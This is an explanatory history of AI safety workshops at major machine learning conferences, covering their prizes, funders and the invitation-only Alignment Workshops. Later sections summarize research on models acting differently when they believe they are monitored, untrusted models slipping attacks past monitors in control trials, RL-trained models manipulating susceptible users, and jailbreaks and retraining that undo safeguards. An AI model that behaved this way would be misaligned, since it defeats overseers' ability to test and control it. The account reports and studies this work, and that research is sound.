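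The detector seems reliable enough for the clearest cases, since audits had put its false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. The evidence is thinner for the borderline cases, because ten passages are a small test and a detector of AI style can't show whether the ideas came from a person. The chairs asked for a version history showing the paper before and after AI edited it, but in the call for papers they had asked only for a statement of how authors used AI. An honest author who hadn't kept old drafts could have struggled to comply, although the chairs were willing to consider other evidence.

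### Safety as a subject in the main track

Position papers and benchmarks together make up a small part of these conferences, so it also matters how the main tracks classify safety research. Since the 2025 edition, authors submitting to ICLR's main track have been able to choose "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations" as a paper's primary area. The category is broad, and a count of its papers would include many on privacy or fairness that have little to do with alignment. But it does mention alignment, which the list in the NeurIPS call still doesn't.

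## The 2022 ML Safety Workshop and the money behind safety events

Organizers of earlier safety workshops had written about reliability, alignment or long-term safety, but rarely mentioned human extinction. The organizers of the ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 announced it as, to their knowledge, the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss existential risks. These are risks of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects. They also offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for authors who explained how their papers related to such risks.

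The claim to be first is fair if the emphasis is on "explicitly". Nick Bostrom had spoken at NIPS in 2015, but at a symposium rather than a workshop. The organizers of ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop accepted five papers on long-term safety in 2019, and the organizers of ICLR's 2021 security workshop invited papers on "futuristic concerns". A newcomer would not have learned from either phrase that some researchers in the field feared extinction.

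The workshop's topics followed *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda by Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. NeurIPS accepted 63 of 106 workshop proposals for 2022, so a place was much easier to get than in 2026. It scheduled 48 of them in person and 15 online. The ML Safety Workshop was one of the online ones, held on 9 December, so it had no flights or hotels to pay for. CAIS, which gave the awards, put the workshop's budget at about $110,000, roughly nine-tenths of which went to prizes.

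### Four areas and a risk equation

The organizers invited papers in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connect these areas to an equation from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the three factors interact. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

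| Area | Purpose | Factor it reduces | Example topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | withstand attacks and unusual situations | vulnerability | adversarial examples |
| Monitoring | detect misuse and unexpected behaviour | exposure | unfamiliar inputs, trojans, transparency |
| Alignment | give models safe goals that reflect human values | hazard | honesty, aversion to power |
| Systemic safety | reduce risks from how people handle and deploy AI | all three | cyberdefence, forecasting, cooperation |

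Most of the work presented at safety workshops since 2018 fell under robustness or monitoring, so a researcher with a new defence against adversarial examples could submit it without changing topic. Systemic safety was less familiar, and included AI tools that might help leaders make better decisions, on the theory that badly informed governments are more likely to misuse AI or go to war over it.

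Hendrycks and Mazeika also explain why they think partial improvements are worth having. They count reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* nines, where

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A success rate of 90 per cent has one nine, and 99.99 per cent has four. Some number of nines is good enough for most products, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that each further nine remains valuable when the risk is existential, because such a catastrophe can happen only once. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, the average time until one occurs is 100 years. Adding a nine cuts the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent and extends the average to 1,000 years. This arithmetic is right if the yearly risk is constant, but an author would still have to show that a method adds nines to a future system and not just to a score on a set of test images.

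### What an x-risk analysis had to contain

To win some of the second $50,000, authors had to explain adequately how their work related to existential risk from AI and engage with existing arguments for such risks or strategies for reducing them. They put these analyses in an appendix. The ML Safety Newsletter described the prize slightly more broadly, as covering "catastrophic or existential risks", and gave 30 September as the deadline.

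*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, published about three months before the deadline, contains the fullest model for an x-risk analysis. Its "x-risk sheet" has 15 questions, of which seven need written answers and eight are boxes to tick.

The first eight questions are about the work's long-term effect. Authors name the dangers it addresses directly and any indirect factors it affects, such as the cost of safety features or an organization's attitude to safety. They then describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, or at least be very useful. Most of the boxes mark warning signs, such as results that rest on strong theoretical assumptions or a method that depends on people being reliable.

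The next six questions ask whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika include these because a more intelligent model may avoid some accidents but can also do more damage. One question requires authors to name a way their own research could bring dangerous AI closer. The last of the 15 questions is for remaining doubts.

This part of the sheet reflects a contested view of what counts as safety research. It lists "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions" among general capabilities, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that training a model on users' preferences may simply make it smarter, since users prefer smarter models. Yet Paul Christiano had spoken on learning from human feedback at the 2017 alignment workshop. Some researchers also believe they have to advance capabilities to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply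 that many neglected problems don't require this, and that safety researchers can wait for others to build the stronger models. A university group can accept this more easily than a company's safety team, which often studies the company's newest model.

They fill in a sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training by other researchers. Like Ian Goodfellow in 2017, they treat an AI with a flawed objective as a kind of attacker, and they argue that training an objective to withstand attack would therefore reduce x-risk. They concede that the paper's norm-ball measure of small changes may not suit objectives, but think the method could carry over once someone finds a better measure. They tick the box for competitive pressure because adversarial training makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs and more expensive to train. They later count these drawbacks in the paper's favour, since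 they mean the method doesn't advance capabilities.

At least one best-paper award went to work on a recognized alignment problem. *All's Well That Ends Well*, by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, used distance-based penalties to stop a reinforcement learning agent from causing side effects while still letting it finish its task, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed penalties of this kind in 2016.

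### Who paid for safety events

Workshops get no travel money from the conference, so some organizers have raised funds elsewhere to bring in outside speakers, according to the NeurIPS 2025 call for workshops. Money for safety events has come largely from organizations that exist to reduce severe risks.

The first sponsors were closely involved in the events. The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored *Algorithms Among Us*, and Richard Mallah helped the official organizers set it up (Conn, 2015, *NIPS Symposium 2015*). The organizers planned to invite posters from the institute's grantees. A year later, CSER co-sponsored *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* at NIPS and said that the workshop encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on safety. Neither announcement gives the amount of the sponsorship.

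Open Philanthropy then made several small grants. It gave Stanford $6,771 for a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security. It also gave $3,500 for best-paper awards at ICLR's 2020 online workshop *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* and $3,000 for the 2021 security workshop. The prizes at the ML Safety Workshop came to more than seven times these three grants combined.

The workshop's prizes were not unusual for 2022. The same issue of the ML Safety Newsletter advertised $50,000 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, $100,000 for models that recognize when a moral question is ambiguous, $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse, and $625,000 for forecasting world events. Together with the workshop's, these prizes totaled over $1.1 million. The newsletter also listed awards of up to $1.5 million from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy, for writing that improved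 its assumptions about the future of AI.

Some of the prize money came from a $1,433,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for CAIS. The grant was mainly for a fellowship for philosophers, but it was also for a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes at "safety-related competitions" at NeurIPS 2022. That description fits the Trojan Detection Challenge, but it may not include the workshop's awards. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* dates the grant to February 2023, two months after the conference.

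In October 2023 Open Philanthropy moved to end its funding of CAIS with an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, meant to cover about a year of operations, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. A field with few funders is vulnerable to such decisions, but workshops cost little, so their organizers can probably replace a lost sponsor more easily than a research institute can.

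Open Philanthropy also paid for events outside the official programme. It gave FAR.AI $166,500 for a two-day alignment workshop before NeurIPS 2023, more than the entire budget of the ML Safety Workshop. In 2024, it provided $30,000 for prizes at the NeurIPS competition on the safety of language models and agents. Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* records a further $12,545 in June 2025 for a workshop in Vancouver. The workshop, held with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, was intended to bring machine learning researchers together with policy experts.

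| Event | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning and Computer Security*, NIPS 2017 | $6,771 | general support |
| *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, ICLR 2020 | $3,500 | paper prizes |
| *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, ICLR 2021 | $3,000 | paper prizes and registrations |
| ML Safety Workshop, NeurIPS 2022 | $100,000 | paper prizes and x-risk analyses |
| Alignment workshop before NeurIPS 2023 | $166,500 | support for a two-day event |
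| Mechanistic interpretability workshop, ICML 2024 | $1,750 | paper prizes |
| Language model and agent safety competition, NeurIPS 2024 | $30,000 | competition prizes |
| Technical AI governance workshop, ICML 2025 | $12,545 | general support |

These sums suggest that $100,000 in prizes was exceptional for a workshop, but they are not full budgets, since several of the events may have had other sponsors.

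Organizations that run events alongside other work now receive much larger sums. FAR.AI received commitments of over $30 million in 2025 for research and building the field, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Funding on this scale lets an organization employ permanent staff to plan events instead of looking for a sponsor each time.

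### Do prizes change what researchers work on?

A doctoral student with a finished paper on unfamiliar inputs can send it to any of several workshops. A share of $50,000 gives the student a reason to choose the safety workshop and to read the arguments about x-risk, and some students who read them may choose a different next project. Hendrycks and Mazeika also hope that published work on these risks will make them a normal subject for the whole field.

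But the student could also write the appendix in an evening and leave the research unchanged. For example, in the sheet for adversarial training, Hendrycks and Mazeika connected that paper to human extinction without altering the research, and they could list "safety culture" as an indirect benefit because the paper gave the field something to measure. Almost any paper with a benchmark could make a similar claim. The question about how the work might do harm is harder to answer with a stock phrase, but an author competing for a prize has little reason to dwell on it.

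CAIS later tried to estimate what the workshop had achieved, using quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is roughly a year of work on adversarial robustness by an average research scientist. CAIS counted a professor as ten scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one, and valued trojan research at ten times adversarial robustness research. It discounted future research by 20 per cent a year because it thought early work does more to shape a growing field.

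| Programme | Cost | Estimated benefit, QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| The same workshop with $75,000 less in prizes | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| ML Safety Social, an informal gathering at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist paid to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

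By these figures the workshop was good value, but most of the prize money added relatively little. The last $75,000 added 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than a quarter of the rate for the first $35,000. CAIS estimated the effect of money on turnout informally, partly by intuition, so the exact ratio means little.

The model can't show whether prizes change what people work on, because that change is one of its assumptions. CAIS did not expect authors to do significantly more relevant research for the workshop than they would have done anyway. Nearly all the estimated benefit comes from an assumed slight shift in what people worked on in later years. CAIS based the size of that shift on the beliefs of people who knew the programmes, said this was not a robust method, and noted that two plausible views could give results more than a thousand times apart. Its figure of about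 $200 per participant implies some 550 people and an average gain of about two-thirds of a QARY each. That gain seems high, even with a few professors among the participants, because CAIS counted anyone who had followed one complete presentation.

The known prizewinners offer little evidence that the awards recruited new people to AI safety. Skalse had already co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which is about alignment, so the award can't have introduced him to the subject. The organizers had also advertised on online forums that safety researchers read, and explained there how academic workshops work. They evidently hoped to draw people from the safety community into academic conferences, as well as academics into safety. People from the safety community would find an x-risk appendix easy to write, and submitting to NeurIPS would be the new and useful part for them.

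Organizers also don't need large prizes to draw a crowd. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's weights and activations to find out how it computes. The first academic workshop on the subject, at ICML 2024, offered $1,750 in prizes. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that its successor at NeurIPS 2025 attracted over 600 people. The subject was already popular, so prizes may still help workshops on less popular ones.

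Some donors instead pay to help researchers meet. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave a small amount through Manifund, a funding website, for extras such as dinners at an interpretability workshop at CVPR, a computer vision conference. He wrote that the workshop "will happen regardless", but that such events help junior researchers meet senior ones and can start collaborations. CAIS based its high estimate for its social on a similar belief, with equally thin evidence. It recommended comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of similar people who had not taken part, which could test both beliefs and the case for prizes.

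## Invitation-only alignment workshops and unconferences, 2017–2026

Since at least 2017, safety organizations have held invitation-only meetings near conferences but outside the official programme, usually in the same week, when many of the right people are already in town. The main series, the Alignment Workshops, drew over 300 people in San Diego in December 2025, equal to about 1 per cent of the attendance at NeurIPS that month.

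### Value alignment in Long Beach

The Future of Life Institute held a meeting on the ethics of value alignment in Long Beach on 9 and 10 December 2017, with the Berggruen Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. It opened with a dinner on the evening of the NIPS workshop *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, which was in the same city, and the timing was presumably deliberate. The Future of Life Institute's *The Ethics of Value Alignment 2017* (2017) lists 33 people, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan, who had helped run the workshop, and Owain Evans, who had spoken at it.

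The NIPS workshop had dealt with how a machine might learn what people want. In *The Ethics of Value Alignment Workshop*, Perry (2017) argued that even a complete technical solution would not settle whose values a machine should learn or who gets to decide. The guests therefore included philosophers, psychologists, an artist and a Buddhist monk, and only about six machine learning researchers. They spent one session on existing technology such as self-driving cars, one on the values a superintelligence should have, and one on how to settle conflicts between values. Each session began with a few very short talks, followed by a moderated discussion.

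The workshops didn't settle much. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018), Perry recalled that participants could not agree even on the minimum conditions for safely deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. His co-organizer Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist, remembered a roboticist who wanted the ethicists to "just tell me what to implement", while the ethicists wanted the engineers to explain which ethical problems they thought they faced.

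Few of these people would have submitted a paper to a NIPS workshop, so inviting them was probably the only way to bring them together. The meeting connected alignment researchers with the humanities but did little to connect them with the thousands of machine learning researchers who had spent the week in the same city.

### Unconferences

An unconference is a meeting whose participants decide the programme. The organizers of TAISU, a four-day technical AI safety unconference in Blackpool in August 2019, promised "an empty schedule" for participants to fill with talks and discussions. To keep the discussion at a high level, they required participants to have some previous involvement in AI safety, such as having attended a training camp.

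Machine learning researchers had already tried the format. At an unconference that OpenAI held in 2016, volunteers moderated two-hour blocks on broad topics such as reinforcement learning. The block on AI safety became an introductory question-and-answer session on subjects from interpretability to weapons, according to Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI unconference on machine learning* (2016). The writer, a moderator, had more interesting conversations than at other conferences but found the popular sessions crowded and noisy. Ian Goodfellow and Geoffrey Hinton helped organize the 2018 edition at Google's Toronto office, according to SOCML's *Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning 2018* (2019). It ended two days before NeurIPS opened in Montréal.

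The AI Safety Unconference ran alongside NeurIPS in Montréal in 2018 and Vancouver in 2019, and returned in New Orleans on 28 November 2022. Orpheus Lummis and Mauricio Luduena organized the 2022 edition in partnership with CAIS, and an individual donor, Nisan Stiennon, funded it. It was free, but people had to apply for one of at most 100 places. The organizers planned half-hour discussions led by participants, ten-minute talks over lunch, and one-to-one meetings. One researcher who considered coming found the announcement vague and late, and by then the necessary flight had sold out. Official workshops are easier to plan for because the conferences announce them months ahead.

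The unconference format can make it easier to speak up. *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (2023), about a participant-run event not tied to a conference, observes that people disagree and ask questions more readily when everyone contributes to the content. Adam Gleave, who later co-founded FAR.AI, said that small discussion groups at the early NeurIPS unconferences had exposed him to new perspectives.

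The best figures on what participants get out of an unconference come from an online one held in May 2024. In Horizon Omega's *Virtual AI Safety Unconference 2024 retrospective*, the organizers report that 400 people registered but only about 60 to 100 took part in sessions, and 19 answered a survey afterwards. The published percentages work out as follows:

| Compared with what they would otherwise have done | Replies |
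|---|---|
| "A game changer" for their career or otherwise | 2 |
| Significantly more valuable | 4 |
| Somewhat of a net positive | 12 |
| A waste of time | 1 |

On average, respondents expected to stay in touch with 1.8 new people. The most enthusiastic participants are the most likely to answer such a survey, so the average across all participants was probably lower.

### The Alignment Workshops

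Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organized the first Alignment Workshop, in San Francisco. FAR.AI hosted the second, with a grant from Open Philanthropy, and has run the series since. Unlike workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, these take applications to attend instead of paper submissions. The dates below come from FAR.AI's *Past Events*, and the attendance figures come from its pages on each workshop.

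| Edition | Date | Conference | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | none | 80 |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | NeurIPS | 149 |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | ICML | 129 |
| Bay Area (Santa Cruz) | 24–25 October 2024 | none | 160 |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | ICLR | over 150 |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | NeurIPS | over 300 |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | none | over 200 |
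| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | ICML | nearly 200 |

Five of the eight workshops were timed to a conference, but this doesn't seem to have affected their size much. Among the others, Santa Cruz drew more people than Vienna, and London slightly more than Seoul. Attendance isn't a good measure of demand, because FAR.AI chooses whom to admit.

The conferences probably mattered more to the gatherings around each workshop than to the workshop itself. In New Orleans, over 500 people came to the evening social, according to *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024). In Vienna, around 250 people came to an open social and nearly 100 to an unconference the next day, which had 18 very short talks and five discussion sessions, according to Tan's *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). Someone in town for ICML could therefore meet safety researchers without getting into the workshop.

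The first programme was partly meant to persuade attendees. *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* lists a talk by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, on "Confronting the Possibility of AGI" and one by Paul Christiano on how misalignment could lead to a takeover. Several of the shorter talks were by people known for work in other fields, including the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. By the San Diego workshop, speakers were mostly reporting tests of existing systems.

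Talks on whether models can tell when they are being tested show the change. A model that can tell might behave better in the test than in use. In San Francisco, Ajeya Cotra discussed how this could make safety hard to measure. Ten months later in New Orleans, Evans warned that future models might cheat on evaluations by drawing on facts from their training that the test doesn't mention, but said that GPT-4 still struggled with complex reasoning of this kind. In San Diego, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, presented measurements of how often models showed awareness of being tested. The rate had risen from 1–2 per cent in Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6 per cent in experimental models, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

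Speakers at the next two meetings took up the same problem. In London, Vincent Conitzer proposed using the game theory of players with imperfect recall to design tests that a model can't distinguish from real use (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026). In Seoul, Lu Wang used a method that sets a model's values against a developer's instruction, and presented evidence that models obey the instruction more often when they believe someone is monitoring them. The effect grew as the stated chance of monitoring rose, so the models seemed to be adjusting to the odds of getting caught (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*).

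AI control, the study of how to limit the harm a model can do even if it is trying to evade its overseers, developed in a similar way. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research set out the strategy in Santa Cruz, comparing it to how companies guard against disloyal employees (Tan (2024), in *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*). A year later in San Diego, Asa Cooper Stickland of the UK's AI Security Institute described three rounds of trials in which one team improved the attacks of an untrusted model and another improved the monitor. When the monitor was allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 6 per cent of attacks still got through, which he considered nowhere near reliable enough.

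Government also took up more of the programme. None of the main talks in San Francisco was on regulation. In London, two officials from the European Union's AI Office explained how the office was implementing the code of practice for AI companies, and in Seoul, staff from European, British and Korean government bodies spoke on a panel. The Seoul committee consisted of professors at KAIST in South Korea and Fudan University in Shanghai, and the speakers included researchers from Fudan, Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Alibaba.

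### The case for and against closed events

Organizers of a closed event don't have to follow conference rules such as the NeurIPS ban on organizers giving talks at their own workshops. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* shows that four of the event's five programme committee members were also speakers. FAR.AI also doesn't need to get approval from new workshop chairs each year, so it can plan several editions ahead.

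This freedom has drawbacks. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 40 presentations in one day, which must have left little time for discussion.

Participants can also talk in confidence. In London and Seoul, everything was off the record by default, including messages on the event's app. Speakers in the main room could go on the record, and anyone could explicitly allow a reporter to use a conversation. Only registered journalists and the organizers could write about the event for news publications, and FAR.AI could remove people who broke the rules or restrict their access to future events (*London Alignment Workshop*). The policy presumably helps employees of rival companies discuss problems that their employers would not want reported.

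FAR.AI publishes many of the talks, so outsiders miss mainly the conversations and some of the panels. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists 32 recorded talks, which do not include the panel of leading funders of alignment research, the discussion with former White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan, or the closing panel with staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Outsiders could probably have learned most from those sessions about who decides what gets funded and released. Events without guest lists can also offer some privacy. The organizers of one official ICLR workshop in 2025 kept the press out so that people would speak openly, and later released the recordings.

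Small invitation-only meetings can also produce joint work. In April 2024, FAR.AI brought together in Berkeley scientists who had independently arrived at similar plans for AI with quantitative safety guarantees. They wrote a position paper on what the plans had in common, and "Guaranteed Safe AI" was a theme of the Vienna workshop three months later. Rival groups rarely arrive at a joint argument through the review of workshop papers, although reviewers can improve an individual author's argument.

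Invitation-only events mainly disadvantage people whom the organizers don't know. An unknown student can get into an official workshop with a good paper, which reviewers often read without seeing the author's name. To attend in London, applicants had to describe their experience, their interest in alignment, their goals and whom they hoped to meet. Even among applicants from one AI safety fellowship, Lim (2026) estimates in *My First AI Safety Workshop*, roughly 15 per cent got an invitation. A machine learning researcher with no particular interest in alignment would have little reason to apply, but might wander into an alignment workshop at NeurIPS from the one next door.

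Selection can also lead to the same people speaking repeatedly. Stephen Casper, who works on robustness and AI policy, spoke at all six editions from Vienna to Seoul. But the organizers have also invited critics. In Vienna, Nicholas Carlini said that researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial examples over a decade and made little progress. He asked alignment researchers to choose their problems and tests more carefully, saying, "Please learn from our mistakes." In London, the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield compared research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, and argued that the scheming research's methods could be circular. Organizers who choose the speakers can ensure that critics are heard, but outsiders cannot require them to do so.

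It is hard to say how much participants gain, because FAR.AI does not appear to have published an attendee survey for any edition. *Past Events* has three testimonials, all from people with a role in the series: Dragan and Brad Knox served on programme committees, and Yoshua Bengio has given three of the keynotes. Knox called it the most productive academic event he had attended for the time it took. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* calls the event "a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream", which seems overstated for a workshop with 149 guests, held the year after ChatGPT came out.

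Lim, who came to AI safety from physics and industry, gives a fuller account. Lim had three or four scheduled meetings a day and asked many people why researchers study a network's activations, which change with every input, more often than its weights. The answers differed, but Lim found it more useful when several people asked in return what exactly Lim wanted to find out. Two people separately recommended the same expert, who criticized Lim's project as if reviewing a paper. A chat over coffee led to a possible collaboration. Lim thought the selectivity helped, because people trusted one another from the start. Lim is one newcomer and wrote the account in the same month as the event, before any collaboration could have produced results.

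A later survey would be better evidence, and it needn't be difficult. The organizers of the 2023 European retreat surveyed participants four months later about its effect on them, and 36 people replied, about 54 per cent of attendees.

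## Language-model safety workshops multiply, 2023–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nine days before the ML Safety Workshop. Until then, researchers studying a long-term safety problem had usually needed to build a small model of it first, such as a grid world with traps or a pinball game with a false reward. Anyone could test ChatGPT, and it had some of the faults that alignment researchers had been discussing in the abstract. Its answers flattered people and included made-up facts, and users could get around its rules with clever prompts. A student with an account and a good idea could now write a safety paper in a few weeks. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, so aligning a model with human preferences had become an ordinary step in making a product.

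Workshop organizers changed their examples accordingly. In 2022, ICLR's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* workshop discussed résumé screening, pretrial release and self-driving cars, and mentioned large models such as GPT-3 as a recent development. In 2023, the *TrustNLP* workshop at ACL, a leading language-technology conference, named ChatGPT among the systems that were hard to use safely and ethically.

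### Socially responsible language modelling

By December 2023, NeurIPS had a workshop devoted to the harms of language models, *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023). Its subject ranged from biased answers to systems that people can't control, and the organizers urged researchers to address such risks from the earliest stages of development. One organizer, David Krueger, had helped run *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* in 2017.

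For the second edition, the organizers wanted the AI safety community to work with researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, according to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024). The two groups had often been at odds, partly because some fairness researchers saw talk of superintelligence as a distraction from existing harms. The organizers also held a panel on whether it is responsible to keep pursuing more general and capable models. SoLaR lists the panellists as Yoshua Bengio, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell and Jeff Clune, who works on open-ended learning.

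Judging by their titles, eight of the 71 papers were about bias, fairness or stereotypes, and five were about models that deceive people, hide what they can do or game their rewards. Others covered legal liability, privacy and translation into Indonesian languages.

In one of the talks, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues described using reinforcement learning to train language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. This is the same alignment problem as in *CoastRunners*, with approval in place of the score, but it is harder to spot because a tester who talks to the model as a typical user would probably see nothing wrong. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that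 such training can produce manipulation but gives little evidence of how often commercial models manipulate users.

### Security, red teaming and pluralistic alignment

In 2024 organizers began to divide the subject among separate workshops. That year NeurIPS hosted SoLaR and workshops on safe generative AI, adversarial machine learning, red teaming, pluralistic alignment and trustworthy agents.

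A language model is secure if attackers can't extract private data from it, steal its weights or undo its safeguards. Jakub Łucki and colleagues gave a talk at SoLaR about one safeguard, machine unlearning, which developers had proposed for removing dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. After a leading unlearning method had been applied to some models, Łucki's team trained them a little further on ten unrelated examples, and most of the dangerous abilities came back. The method had evidently hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, which matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

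In a red-teaming study presented at the same workshop, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make images that would act as universal jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safety training, for models that accept both images and text. The images reliably broke the models they were designed for but hardly ever worked on others. By contrast, many of the text attacks in Gray Swan's later contest worked across models with little change. The poor transfer of images is good news for companies that keep their weights secret, because an attacker can't easily prepare an image on an open model and then use it on a closed one. Someone may yet find a method that transfers, though.

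Pluralistic alignment starts from the fact that people disagree, so there may be no single set of preferences to align a model with. The position paper by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues had asked how to combine people's views into one decision. Another approach is to model the differences and serve people differently. In PAL, a method that Daiwei Chen and colleagues presented at SoLaR, each answer is a point in a space, and each person *i* has an ideal point *a*ᵢ in the same space. The person prefers answer *x* to answer *y* if

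‖*x* − *a*ᵢ‖ < ‖*y* − *a*ᵢ‖

The ideal point is a weighted average of a few prototypes that everyone shares:

*a*ᵢ = Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ *p*ₖ

Suppose answers differ only in length, with a short one at 2 and a long one at 8, and PAL has two prototype users, an expert whose ideal point is 3 and a beginner whose ideal point is 9. The expert prefers the short answer, which is 1 away, to the long one, which is 5 away. The beginner prefers the long one. A user halfway between them has an ideal point of 6 and also prefers the long one. A model that gives each answer a single score has to be wrong about either the expert or the beginner. Since all users share the same prototypes, PAL only has to learn a new user's weights on them, which takes far fewer ratings than learning that person's tastes from scratch.

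Chen and colleagues found that PAL predicted preferences about as well as strong existing methods. They also found that the usual datasets contained little disagreement to model, because their creators had given raters strict instructions about what to prefer. Better methods may therefore not help much until someone collects better data.

### Trust and governance

Trustworthiness was a common theme in 2025. The term usually covers reliability, honesty about uncertainty, privacy, fairness and resistance to attack. Sui, Alquier and colleagues list 40 workshops in *Workshops at ICLR 2025*, including one on building trust in language models, one on hallucination (false model output presented as fact) and one on watermarks that identify AI-generated content.

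Governance means the laws, standards and institutions that determine how people build and use AI. Technical researchers can help regulators by making requirements testable. The organizers of a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on constrained optimization proposed writing requirements such as fairness or safety into training as explicit constraints, as safe reinforcement learning does with its cost limit. According to NeurIPS, a regulator could then test whether the model satisfies them. This works only for requirements that can be written as formulas, which excludes many of the duties in a typical law.

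Two other workshops in San Diego were about preventing misuse. One, on biosecurity safeguards for generative AI, was probably the workshop most directly concerned with catastrophe that year. The other, Lock-LLM, was about making models that outsiders can't copy, retrain, compress or edit without permission. Companies would want this to protect their property, and safety researchers because retraining can remove safeguards, as Łucki and colleagues had shown. The same protections would also hinder outside researchers, who often need to retrain a model to study it.

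SoLaR left NeurIPS that year for COLM, a newer conference on language models. In a talk there, listed by SoLaR (2025), David Duvenaud argued that "Alignment is Not Enough". He was concerned about institutions and states seeking power once AI can do most human work. Governments and companies now depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives people some power over them. If AI takes over those roles, an institution could neglect most of the population even if all its AI systems do exactly what they are told. Duvenaud had co-organized the 2017 alignment workshop, so this was a considerable change of emphasis. No experiment can yet test the argument, and it depends heavily on how far voters and courts could still restrain such institutions.

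### Agents

*Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond* treated agents separately because, its organizers wrote, they "act autonomously and make irreversible real-world decisions" (ICLR). A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a file before the user can intervene.

The workshop was first held at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026 and again at ICML in Seoul in July. A third edition is due at NeurIPS in Sydney in December, less than eight months after the first. *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* took 14 months to reach three editions. The organizers of the ICLR edition called it the first dedicated venue for the subject, but NeurIPS 2024 had already hosted one, *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*.

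ICLR 2026 also hosted *Agentic AI in the Wild*, which dealt with hallucination. Its organizers pointed out that mistakes matter more when a model makes a series of decisions without supervision. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a serious, uncaught error, about 63 per cent of 100-step tasks will contain at least one.

A third ICLR workshop that year, *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, covered trustworthy AI in general but accepted many papers on agents. One of them, *AgentMisalignment*, measures how readily agents do things their users didn't intend, such as avoiding oversight. More capable agents tended to do such things more readily. The personality set in an agent's instructions sometimes affected the results more than the choice of model, so a company can't rely on a safety test that someone else ran with different instructions.

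Another paper, *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities*, bears on whether testing can work at all. Suppose an agent misbehaves at random in one run out of 10,000. A tester who tries it 1,000 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing this even once:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

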